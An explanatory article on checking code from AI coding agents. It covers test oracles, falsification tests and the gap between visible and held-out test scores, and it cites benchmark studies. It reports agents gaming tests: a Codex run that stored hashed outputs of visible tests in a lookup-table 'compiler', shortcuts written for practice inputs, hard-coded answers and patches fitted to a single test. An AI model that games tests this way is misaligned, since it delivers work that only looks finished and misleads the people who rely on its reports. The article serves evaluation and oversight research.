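# Checking Code Written by AI Agents: Independent Oracles, Falsification Tests and Overfitted Test Suites

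## What a passing test suite shows and what it leaves open

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading a code repository, editing files and running commands. Given a task in ordinary language, it writes code, runs tests and fixes failures, usually until every test it can run passes. Programmers call this result "green", after the colour testing tools use to report success. The agent then reports that the task is done, and someone has to decide whether it is. Agents write code faster than people can review it line by line, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) argues that human control therefore has to shift from the code to the evidence about the code. In practice, that evidence is mostly tests. Software engineers worked out much of what a passing test can show decades before agents existed, and their results apply to agents with little change.

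### The request, the specification and the tests

The requirement is what the person who asked for the software needs it to do. The specification is the written statement of that requirement, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

A program that splits money illustrates the difference. It receives a sum in whole cents and a list of people, each with a weight, and divides the sum in proportion to the weights. The specification requires that every share be a whole number of cents, that the shares add up to the total, and that no share be more than one cent from its exact proportion, which is the total times the person's weight divided by the sum of all weights. If three people with equal weights split 100 cents, the exact proportion is 33⅓ cents each, so one person gets 34 cents and the others get 33. The specification leaves open who gets the extra cent.

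Even here, the specification and the requirement differ. Read literally, the specification permits 49 and 51 when two people with equal weights split 100 cents, since each share is only one cent away from 50, but hardly anyone splitting a bill wants that.

Sion and April, following Zave and Jackson, describe two links between the need and the program. The program P must satisfy the specification S, and S together with assumptions W about the surroundings must guarantee the requirement R (P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R). If the code that calls the bill-splitter passes in whole euros where the splitter expects cents, the first link holds but people still receive the wrong amounts. Testing the program against its specification checks only the first link.

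A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is the means of judging whether the program's output for that input is correct. The oracle is often just an expected answer that someone wrote down. Visible tests are those the agent can run or read while it works. Held-out tests check the code against the same specification, but the agent never sees them. Suppose the bill-splitting job comes with two visible tests: 100 cents with weights 1 and 1 must give 50 and 50, and 90 cents with weights 1 and 2 must give 30 and 60.

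Two wrong programs, F1 and F2, pass both. F1 rounds each share separately to the nearest cent. F2 rounds every share down and gives the whole remainder to the last person.

| Total and weights | Correct shares | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100; 1, 1 (visible) | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 90; 1, 2 (visible) | 30, 60 | 30, 60 | 30, 60 |
| 100; 1, 1, 1 | 33, 33, 34 in any order | 33, 33, 33 (a cent missing) | 33, 33, 34 |
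| 101; 1, 1, 1 | 33, 34, 34 in any order | 34, 34, 34 (a cent too many) | 33, 33, 35 (last share 1⅓ cents too high) |

### Why wrong programs that pass are so numerous

More two-person tests would not reveal the bug in F2, because F2 splits every two-person bill correctly. Rounding both shares down leaves at most one cent over, so the last person never pays more than a cent above the exact share. But when forty people with equal weights split 39 cents, F2 charges thirty-nine of them nothing and the last one 39 cents.

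A test constrains a program's behaviour on one input only. For example, neither visible test covers splitting 99 cents between two people with equal weights. There are 100 ways to split 99 cents into whole-cent shares, from 0 and 99 to 99 and 0, and two of them meet the specification. If a total of 97 cents is also untested, there are 100 × 98 = 9,800 possible behaviours on the two inputs together, and four of them are right. Each further untested input makes the correct behaviours a smaller fraction of the possible ones.

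Testing every input would show whether the code is correct, but this is seldom feasible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can sample only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

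Counting possible behaviours overstates the danger, since nobody writes programs by picking behaviours at random. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured the imbalance between wrong and correct passing programs on 69 real defects in eight open-source applications. They studied SPR and Prophet, two repair tools that try many small edits to fix a bug, such as adding a condition to an if-statement, and keep those that pass the test suite. The candidate edits included no correct one for 45 of the defects, and at most four for any of the rest. Wrong edits that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and by up to a thousand to one. In one application, php, the ratio was only tens to one, which Long and Rinard attribute to its test suite having about ten times as many test cases as any other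 in the set. This compares only one project with seven, but it fits the expectation that a stronger suite filters out more wrong programs and still lets many through.

The same study shows why passing programs are often correct. In their standard configuration, the two tools could generate a correct edit for 19 defects, and for 15 of these the first passing edit Prophet found was correct. Prophet ranks candidates by features it learned from successful human fixes, so information from outside the test suite determined which of the many passing programs it produced. A coding agent has far more such information, including the task description and the surrounding code, but a passing test suite doesn't show whether the agent used that information well on a given job.

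*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch that passed the project's official test without fixing the reported bug. In Django, a Python web framework, calling flush on a command's output object had no effect, when it should have pushed waiting text out at once. The test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed even though the explicit call still did nothing. The patch also caused a crash on output objects that have no flush method, which had worked before. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

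### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The remark was a corollary to his argument about mechanisms that people treat as black boxes, and he wanted programmers to build programs whose inner structure they could reason about. The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a small, finite set of inputs, passing a test on every one of them amounts to a proof. The bill-splitter has no such limit on its totals, its weights or the number of people.

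The remark follows from the logic of general claims. "This program splits every bill correctly" is a claim about every possible bill, so one wrong split refutes it, but a thousand correct ones don't prove it. In *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, Meyer (2008) calls a failed test a falsification in the sense of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that observation can refute scientific theories but never verify them. Meyer therefore defines testing a program as trying to make it fail. He adds that a passing test is relevant to quality only if it failed earlier, because it then shows that a fault has been removed.

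A pass is still evidence that a program is correct, but its strength depends on how many wrong programs would have failed, which the pass itself doesn't show. Suppose an agent's program is judged 50% likely to be correct before testing, and correct programs always pass. If nine in ten of the plausible wrong programs would pass too, a pass raises that likelihood to about 53%. If only one in ten would, a pass raises it to about 91%.

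A falsification test uses an input chosen to make a specific, plausible wrong implementation fail. Splitting 101 cents among three people is such a test for F2. Splitting 100 cents among three exposes F1 but not F2, which splits that amount correctly. Gao used a falsification test as a follow-up check on the flush patch. The check cleared the record of earlier flushes after the write, then called flush and looked for a new one. The faulty patch failed, and the patches from another model that had repaired the explicit call passed.

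### The oracle problem

The expected answers have been available so far, but in most software they are not. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call the difficulty of distinguishing desired from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". They trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978, and note that research on generating inputs automatically has advanced much further than research on judging the outputs.

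Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty with a leap-year function that returns false for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up. It is harder to work out the correct way to split 1,234,567 cents among forty people with uneven weights, although it is easy to check whether a proposed split adds up to the total.

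An oracle can accept incorrect behaviour or reject correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle D with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, G(a) ⇒ D(a). In general, no oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two mistakes misses and false alarms, and treats oracles as fallible aids to a decision.

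A false oracle is a test that rejects a correct implementation. If a test requires 100 cents to be split among three people as 34, 33 and 33, in that order, a program that gives the extra cent to the last person will fail, though it meets the specification. Real test suites contain the same mistake. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a Django issue in which a date-picking form element crashed when a request supplied an enormous year, month or day. The issue says only that the crash should be fixed, but the test accepts only the string "0-0-0", so it fails a repair that returns the submitted values, as the element already does for other invalid dates. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues that human annotators had already screened for such defects, and both models flagged 23% of them. On tasks whose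 status was known, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, so the 23% figure is rough but unlikely to be an artefact.

A failed test refutes a program only if the test's oracle is correct. The failure itself shows only that the program and the test disagree, so somebody has to check the specification to find out which is wrong. The test runner can also be at fault. Sion and April first counted 323 of their verifiers' tests as invalid because they failed on a reference implementation known to be correct. They later found that the test runner had called 282 of these tests without the arguments they needed, so the tests crashed on every program.

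### Three ways a green suite misleads

When an agent's work ends once the tests pass, passing them becomes its goal. Sion and April observe that nothing in the loop gives the agent a reason to prefer passing programs that also meet the specification over those that don't. In the extreme case, the bill-splitter contains no division and returns 50 and 50 when the total is 100, and 30 and 60 when it is 90. Experiments on larger tasks have found milder forms in capable agents, whose programs handle the tested features but not combinations of them. Held-out tests can expose all of these failures because the agent had no chance to fit its code to those tests.

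Even without such pressure, a passing suite can mislead if the code and tests share a misreading of the specification. Imagine an agent that takes "in proportion" to mean that it should round each share on its own. It writes F1, then adds a test that expects 100 cents split among three people to give 33, 33 and 33. All the tests pass, although these shares total only 99 cents. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over successive stages, shows that an agent's own tests can address every criterion in the specification and still contain a wrong expected result. More tests based on the same misreading repeat the error, and so do held-out tests if their author misread the specification in the same way. Copying expected answers from the finished code is no better because, as Mughal and Bilal note, such an oracle detects later changes but not bugs already present. An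 independent oracle helps because its expected answers come from neither the code under test nor the reasoning that produced it.

The remaining case is harder to notice because the agent's code is correct. Suppose the agent delivers a working bill-splitter with only the two visible tests, and months later somebody simplifies it into F2. The tests still pass, but the last person on every long bill starts to overpay.

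This was the only one of the three failures that Sion and April observed in their experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services from precise specifications, and in all 15 runs the program passed the hidden tests. One service handled payments, and a client could attach a key to a payment so that sending the payment twice would charge only once. The key had to be tied to the user, not the login session. The agent got this right every time but never tested it. When Sion and April planted faults that tied such keys, or the markers for paging through results, to the session, the agent's own tests missed them in all ten trials. Tests from a fresh instance of the same model, which worked from the specification before seeing the code, caught them in six. Sion and April acknowledge that the services were small and the specifications unusually careful, so the absence of the other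 two failures is weak evidence about ordinary work.

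## How coding agents come to pass tests without meeting the requirement

On jobs larger than the three services in Sion and April's experiment, agents often deliver programs that pass nearly all the visible tests but fail many of the held-out ones. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because the process keeps whichever code scores best on the tests the agent can run.

### Keeping the version with the best visible score

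On long jobs, a second program often manages the agent's cycle of testing and revising. It starts the agent many times, stores every version of the code with its test score, picks the version the agent should develop next, and finally delivers one, usually the version that passes the largest number of visible tests.

Suppose such a program has to choose between two versions of the bill-splitter. The first can divide a bill among any number of people, but it returns the shares in reverse order when the weights differ. It passes the visible test with equal weights and fails the other, because it returns 60 and 30 instead of 30 and 60. The second version only returns the two answers the tests expect. It passes both tests, so the program chooses it, even though the first version splits every equal-weight bill correctly and needs only a small repair.

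The visible-to-held-out gap, written Δ, captures what the visible score hides. For a program c, it is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests of the same specification:

Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_held-out(c)

The visible score equals the held-out score plus the gap. In a process that keeps the version with the highest visible score, a one-point rise in the gap therefore counts as much as a one-point rise in the held-out score. The process selects a good version if the versions differ mainly in how much of the specification they implement, but if some score higher because of code that works only on the visible tests, it may select one of those.

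Choosing the attempt with the best visible score still helps on average. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen recent models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up an interpreter or designing an aircraft. They scored attempts both on cases the agents could test against and on hidden cases, from 0 (no better than the starting point) to 100 (an estimate of the best attainable result). On the 21 tasks that allowed both scores, the attempt with the best visible score did 6.4 points better on the hidden cases than an average attempt, about half the gain from a perfect choice. In 44 of the 294 combinations of model and task, however, it did worse than average. On the eight software tasks, choosing by visible score achieved only a third of the possible gain, and 134 of 896 attempts (about one in seven) passed every visible check but scored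 zero on the hidden cases.

Choosing among programs by their test results can't help when correct and incorrect programs produce the same results. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures this loss separately from others on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, using 500 attempts per task and tests that a model wrote. At least one attempt was correct on about 80% of the tasks. CodeT, which chooses programs by their agreement with the tests, picked a correct one on 54.7%. The best possible use of the same test results would have reached 61.7%. The remaining 18.6 points were out of reach because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on those tests.

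Tests can also lead to the choice of a wrong program if they share its mistake. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. Five models, all small or old by current standards, wrote 64 programs per task, along with tests for choosing among them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on one benchmark, the share of tasks where a wrong program was chosen even though a correct one was available rose from 4.7% to 12%. The model's tests contained fewer inputs that contradicted the false sentence. When the study kept the same programs and removed the sentence only from the prompts for the tests, such wrong choices became rarer. In the bill-splitter's case, a note claiming that totals always divide evenly could likewise lead to a wrong choice, since neither the code nor the tests would deal with a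 leftover cent.

### Thirty systems, each with two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured the gap for agents that build whole systems from scratch. Each of its 30 tasks supplies a plain-language specification, starter code with empty functions, and a visible test suite. The visible tests exercise features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a SQL database, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows, and filtering the groups separately, and a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the system in such combinations. A reference implementation passes both suites on every task, so a gap of zero is attainable.

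The study made about 2,000 runs with three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, whatever its general ability, and differences between models appeared only on the held-out tests. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but the strongest models had gaps too. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the managing program chose between versions.

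The gap also grew with task size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the number of lines in the reference implementation. The gap's 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (28 in the abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but none of the held-out ones.

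Task size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it is a rough guide to the gap on a given task. The larger tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to their code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines, while those over 25,000 lines averaged 54 for 45,600, or about one per thousand. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from sparser tests rather than from task size itself. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that, as a system grows, the ways its features can interact multiply much faster than the tests of single features.

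### A lookup table and a database of separate parts

The largest gap that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail comes from writing a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. In one run, Codex compiled the C programs in the visible tests with GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, ran them, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Each entry paired an output with a hash, a short code computed from the test program's text. The finished "compiler" hashed whatever program it received, looked up the output and produced instructions that printed it. It could not translate any program missing from the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

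Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The managing program, AIDE, selected the lookup table over the compiler, as its rule required.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

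The agent wrote the table, but it was delivered because of the selection rule. A person comparing the two reports by their visible scores alone would have made the same choice. The real compiler was unfinished and not worth shipping either, but further work could have built on it.

The other case is a SQL database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate, working routines for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but they shared no record of which columns existed, what aliases a query had given them, or which columns a join had added. One held-out query joined an employee table to a department table, grouped the result by a column from the join and filtered the groups. It failed because the grouping routine could not find a column the join had added.

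No visible test required the routines to share anything, so an agent fixing failures one by one could pass them all without designing the common part. Zhao and colleagues call this feature isolation. They sorted the generated programs by type of outcome and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Feature isolation and missed edge cases were much more common, especially among weaker models.

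### More search and more visible tests

AIDE keeps a tree of versions, selects the most promising and has the agent repair it, improve it or draft a new one. Zhao and colleagues compared it with two simpler strategies. Linear revises one version repeatedly and delivers the last, while Autoresearch also follows a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. How the strategies ranked by the gap between visible and held-out scores depended on the agent. For Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap and AIDE the best held-out score. For OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and for Claude Code the three were close together. This suggests that choosing by score is not the whole cause of the gap, since Linear should then have had the smallest one. The tests shape the program even under Linear, because the agent sees the failures and revises until the visible tests pass.

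Longer search did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the most severe gaps often grew in later steps. Zhao and colleagues also reprint an earlier study of theirs in which agents sped up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the piece alone, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model with it. Between step 10 and step 100, the difference between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault, since a faster piece barely speeds up training if the original took little of the training time.

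The same problem affected older program repair tools. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that, in Long and Rinard's experiments, a larger set of candidate edits led to fewer correct repairs when the tool accepted an early edit that passed the tests. A wider search finds more correct edits, but also more incorrect ones that pass.

Showing the agent harder tests did not reliably narrow the gap in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. They left the held-out tests unchanged and added visible tests in two steps, first tests that combined features, then more of these at about the difficulty of the held-out suite. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 once the agent could see tests that combined features. On the C compiler, it rose by 25 points, which they attribute to the larger set of tests placing conflicting demands on closely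 connected code. On several other tasks, it hardly changed.

The SQL result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about nine points, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. Still, Zhao and colleagues' explanation is reasonable. They say combined tests help an agent that could build the shared part but had no reason to, and do little for an agent that can't build it.

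*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for coding agents asked to build other agents, which are programs that apply a language model and some tools to one recurring job. On two of these tasks, going from zero to two visible example cases raised the held-out score by about 30 points out of 100. Adding two more examples made no difference on one task and lowered the score from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other. Each score is an average of three runs, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that a few more examples solve the problem.

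### Does the gap measure gaming or harder tests?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. Their SQL case doesn't fit this reading, because they say the agent was not deliberately gaming anything. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the held-out tests are harder.

If every feature of a database works 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, the database passes about 95% of single-feature tests. A query that needs three features works only if all three do, which happens about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The two pass rates differ by about nine percentage points even though nobody fitted the program to the tests.

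Some held-out tests also check behavior that the visible tests omit. In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover features of valid ones. A compiler that translated every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would fail all 61 and score about 80%. This omission accounts for almost all of the 14.5-point gap for Claude's C Compiler, which a developer supervised and never tuned to this benchmark. The C language requires compilers to report these errors, so a compiler that fails the tests has a real defect, but a gap caused by missing visible tests doesn't show whether an agent gamed the tests.

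Every model that Cole and colleagues tested scored lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, by 18 points on average, but they warn that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting. Harder cases, a deliberate change in the type of case, differences in scoring and noise can all produce one. For the design of concrete buildings, they could check how much of the gap came from the cases. They used the best known designs for each building as a baseline for how much scores fall between the visible and hidden sets. The agents' scores fell by a further 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a wide margin of error, and about half of that extra drop was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

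The objection is weaker where the visible and hidden cases come from the same source. Cole and colleagues had nine such tasks, and on five of them the gap was 3.1 points or less, as one would expect if agents had built programs that work in general. But the gap was large on two software tasks: 25 points for speeding up MicroPython, a small interpreter for the Python language, and 54 for compressing a record of database changes into a short script. Harder tests are a poor explanation for one model's results on MicroPython, because the researchers found that it had added shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of speeding up the interpreter itself.

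Wang and colleagues also drew visible and held-out cases from one pool in the five tasks where an agent had to improve an existing program. The managing program kept the version with the best visible score. On average, that version scored 13.1 points higher than the starting program on the visible cases and 1.8 points higher on the held-out ones. The researchers read the code and found parts written for particular visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On a benchmark of office-style tasks, two models matched keywords in each request to prepared instructions for the kinds of task they had seen. One gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on held-out ones, and the other gained 8.1 and lost 15.2.

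The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger still in their ten tasks of building an agent from scratch. Eleven runs ended with a visible score of 90 or more, and their held-out scores averaged 9.9. The same objection applies here, because the builders saw only two example cases and the held-out cases were designed to cover parts of the specification that the examples left out. However, one of the eleven programs did contain hard-coded answers to its two examples.

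Agents seldom openly try to score points without doing the work. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 of their trials and found such attempts in 38, or 1.3%, and only eight of those earned any points. This count is compatible with the 14 in 25 that Wang and colleagues found, because they counted any code fitted to visible cases, while Cole and colleagues counted attempts to avoid the task, such as hunting for hidden answers. Both groups used unusually demanding tasks, and Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which the leading models already did well, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary programming.

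"Reward hacking" broadly means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for, and both the SQL database and the lookup table fit that definition. But most readers will take the phrase to imply intent, and there is no evidence of intent for most of these programs. "Test overfitting" is a safer name for passing the visible tests while failing held-out tests of the same specification. Comparing the visible and held-out scores gives the size of the gap, but finding its cause requires reading the code.

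The remedy depends on why the program fails. If the combinations are hard, the program needs a better agent, more time or a smaller task. If it fails because of code written for the visible tests, the person who commissioned it should discard that code and stop choosing versions by their score on those tests alone.

### Overfitted repairs in existing projects

Most programming work changes existing software, and a model often wrote the visible tests for that work. When a user reports a bug, usually no test for the repair exists yet, so some repair systems have a model write one from the bug report and then use that test to accept or revise the patch.

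*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such tests can be trusted on 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, one tool, Agentless, produced a patch, and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue and the old code. The tests that the project's own developers had written for the repair stayed hidden until the end. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. Both models are old and newer ones may do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The study's findings on what happened when the models revised their work are more useful.

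When a patch failed its generated test, Ahmed and colleagues let the model revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times, until the two agreed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 of the 220 failing patches passed their generated tests after this process, but 14 of those 22 still failed the hidden tests. Of the other eight, one had already been correct before the revision, and two previously solved tasks were no longer solved, so the net gain was five solved tasks. The process raised the overall share of overfitted patches to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Overfitting still occurred when the model was told only whether it had passed.

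In one of these cases, from Django, the revised patch converted a value to JSON and returned the empty-value placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The patch passed the generated test but failed other cases in the hidden test.

A patch can pass a correct test for the bug and still break other parts of the program. Ahmed and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o the developers' own tests and let them revise their patches until the patches passed. Of the resulting patches, 13 of 223 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o broke something that had worked before.

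Wu and colleagues stress that these figures describe only patches that had already passed a generated test in one set-up, and don't show that revising code with the help of tests is harmful in general. Some patches may also have failed the hidden tests because the tests were too strict. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict, and 61% of the patches that had failed only because of those tests then passed. Loosening can also let wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither of their judges had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of overly strict tests than the 61% alone. Some of the 50 and 58 failing patches may therefore have been acceptable repairs.

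The problem is older than language models. In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), Smith and colleagues gave automatic repair tools one set of tests for small student programs and judged the patches with another, independently written set. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, stronger tests during repair were associated with better results on the independent tests, but trimming patches to the smallest change that still passed did not remove the overfitting. Smith and colleagues also found that some patches novice programmers had written by hand were overfitted. Anyone who works until a fixed set of tests passes can end up with such a patch, which is another reason not to infer intent when code passes its tests without meeting the requirement.

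### Signs of an overfitted program

Judging overall code quality is a poor way to find these programs. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the source code of every agent the builders had created from scratch. Excluding the weakest builder, agents that scored zero on the held-out cases received 44.2 points for their code, and the rest received 45.8.

Some code looked complete but did not do what the task required. In 28 of the 33 modified programs that builders delivered in another set of tasks, new features were missing, were never called, or ran only in part. One of these programs, a documentation tool, produced valid output on every held-out case but left four of the five required categories empty.

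Reviewers therefore need to look for signs of overfitting, and a tool can measure one of them, the share of changed lines that a test runs. Ahmed and colleagues compared patches that had all passed their generated tests, and found that the tests ran an average of 90% of the changed lines in overfitted patches and 95% in correct ones. The difference is too small to decide a single case, but a changed line that no test runs is a good place to start reading.

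The table pairs each pattern with a sign reviewers can look for in the code, the tests or the output. The patterns come from the studies named, but most of the signs are inferences from how the programs failed. None of the studies measured how often a reviewer would catch them. Reviewers need separate checks for altered tests and for working code placed outside the deliverable, as in *Building to the Test* (2026).

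| Pattern | Example | Reported by | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | A "compiler" that looks up the output of known programs | Zhao and colleagues | Test inputs, their hashes or expected outputs in the delivered code; a large table of data where the task calls for processing |
| Branches for visible cases | Keywords that select prepared instructions | Wang and colleagues | Conditions that mention names, phrases or values from the visible cases; a reworded request that gets a different treatment |
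| Shortcuts for practice inputs | Faster practice programs on an unchanged interpreter | Cole and colleagues | Large gains on the supplied programs and little or none on a new one of the same kind |
| Features that work only singly | SQL grouping that cannot find a joined column | Zhao and colleagues | Routines that each keep their own record of the same data; failure on the first input that needs two features |
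| Behaviour no visible test asks for | A compiler that accepts invalid programs | Zhao and colleagues | Only valid inputs in the visible tests; no code that rejects anything |
| Hollow features | Valid output with four of five categories empty | Wang and colleagues | Functions that nothing calls; empty fields in well-formed output |
| Patch fitted to one test | A placeholder returned whenever conversion fails | Ahmed and colleagues | Changed lines that no test runs; a catch-all error handler that returns a default value |
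| Misreading shared by code and tests | Tests that avoid inputs contradicting a false premise | He and colleagues | Test inputs that all meet a condition the specification never states |

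## What an agent's own tests and reviews are worth as evidence

When an agent reports that a job is done, it usually points to tests it ran, often ones it wrote itself. Some teams also ask a second model to review the change. Both kinds of evidence take little human effort, since nobody has to work out a correct answer by hand. But the agent writes its tests from the same understanding of the task as its code, and a reviewing model can overlook the same mistakes as the first one.

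### Tests that copy the program's behaviour

Suppose a programmer asks a model to write tests for F1, the bill-splitter that rounds each share separately. A test that splits 100 cents by three equal weights needs an expected answer, and the quickest way to get one is to read or run the code, which returns 33, 33 and 33. A test with that answer passes as long as the bug remains and fails when somebody fixes it so that one person pays 34 cents, which makes the fix look like the mistake.

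A more careful model might write a test that checks that the shares add up to 100, as they must. This test fails on F1, as it should. But many test-generation tools keep only the tests that pass on the current code and have the model rewrite or discard the rest. Such a tool would rewrite or discard this test, even though it found the bug, and keep the one that would fail if the bug were fixed.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort generated tests into four kinds by running each one on a faulty program and on a correct version of it. Here are the four kinds with F1 as the faulty program:

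| Kind of test | Result on F1 | Result on a correct splitter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Three equal shares of 100 cents add up to 100 |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 100 cents among three gives 33, 33, 33 |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 100 cents between two gives 50, 50 |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 100 cents among three gives 30, 30, 40 |

To measure how often generated tests enforce a fault and how often they reveal it, the researchers took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change, seeing the code before and after the change but no correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others passed on both versions or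 failed on both.

Even this small share of fault-revealing tests is more than a developer would normally get. The model had six attempts to make each test pass on the faulty code, and the study kept the tests that still failed. Ordinary tools would have deleted them, including every test that revealed a fault, because such a test fails on the faulty code.

Even after several later changes to the same project, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers put the faults from many changes into one codebase, the project's own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them. This is weak evidence about how well those tests detect faults in general, because the study had selected faults that they initially missed. The faults were small artificial edits, and the model worked from code alone, with no statement of what the change should do. The percentages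 may therefore be different for an agent that has a specification.

Two earlier studies, summarised by Charoosaei and colleagues, had similar results. Konstantinou and colleagues found that when models write expected answers, they tend to follow what a program does instead of what it should do. In a follow-up on single functions, tests that a model generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. Because these tests still detected some faults, models evidently don't just copy the code. They presumably get some of the right answers from a function's name or comments, or from general knowledge of the problem.

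An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also repeat its own misreading without copying anything. *FeatureArc* recorded a very simple version of this, in which the held-out tests for new behaviour would not compile against the agent's code. This happened through the agent's fault in 228 of the 1,304 stages that failed those tests. Usually the interface didn't match, for example because a function was missing or a parameter had the wrong type. The specification for the current stage gave 44% of the missing names, and an earlier specification gave another 31%. The agent's own tests could not detect a missing name because they called each function by whatever name the agent had given it.

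### Tests without an expected answer

Some tests don't compare the output with an expected answer. For example, a test can call the bill-splitter and check only that it returned something. F1, F2 and a function that always returns zeros would all pass that test.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for such tests in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that five coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects. The pull requests contained 86,156 new or modified test files. A program searched the added lines for assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a condition doesn't hold. In 80.2% of the files, it found no assertions or only ones the study classes as weak, such as a check that a result exists. The study classes a comparison with a specific value as strong.

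The 80% exaggerates the problem. Because the search covered only added lines, a small edit to a test file full of good assertions could count as having none. New test files give a fairer picture because every line in them is an added line. The share of new files with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of them, so these figures don't describe current agents. But they show that counting test files, or the lines that tests run, is a poor way to judge how much an agent has checked.

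The classification also does not measure whether an assertion is correct. The test that expects 33, 33 and 33 would count as strong because it compares values. A test that checks whether a leap-year function returns true for 2000 could count as weak, although true is the complete correct answer.

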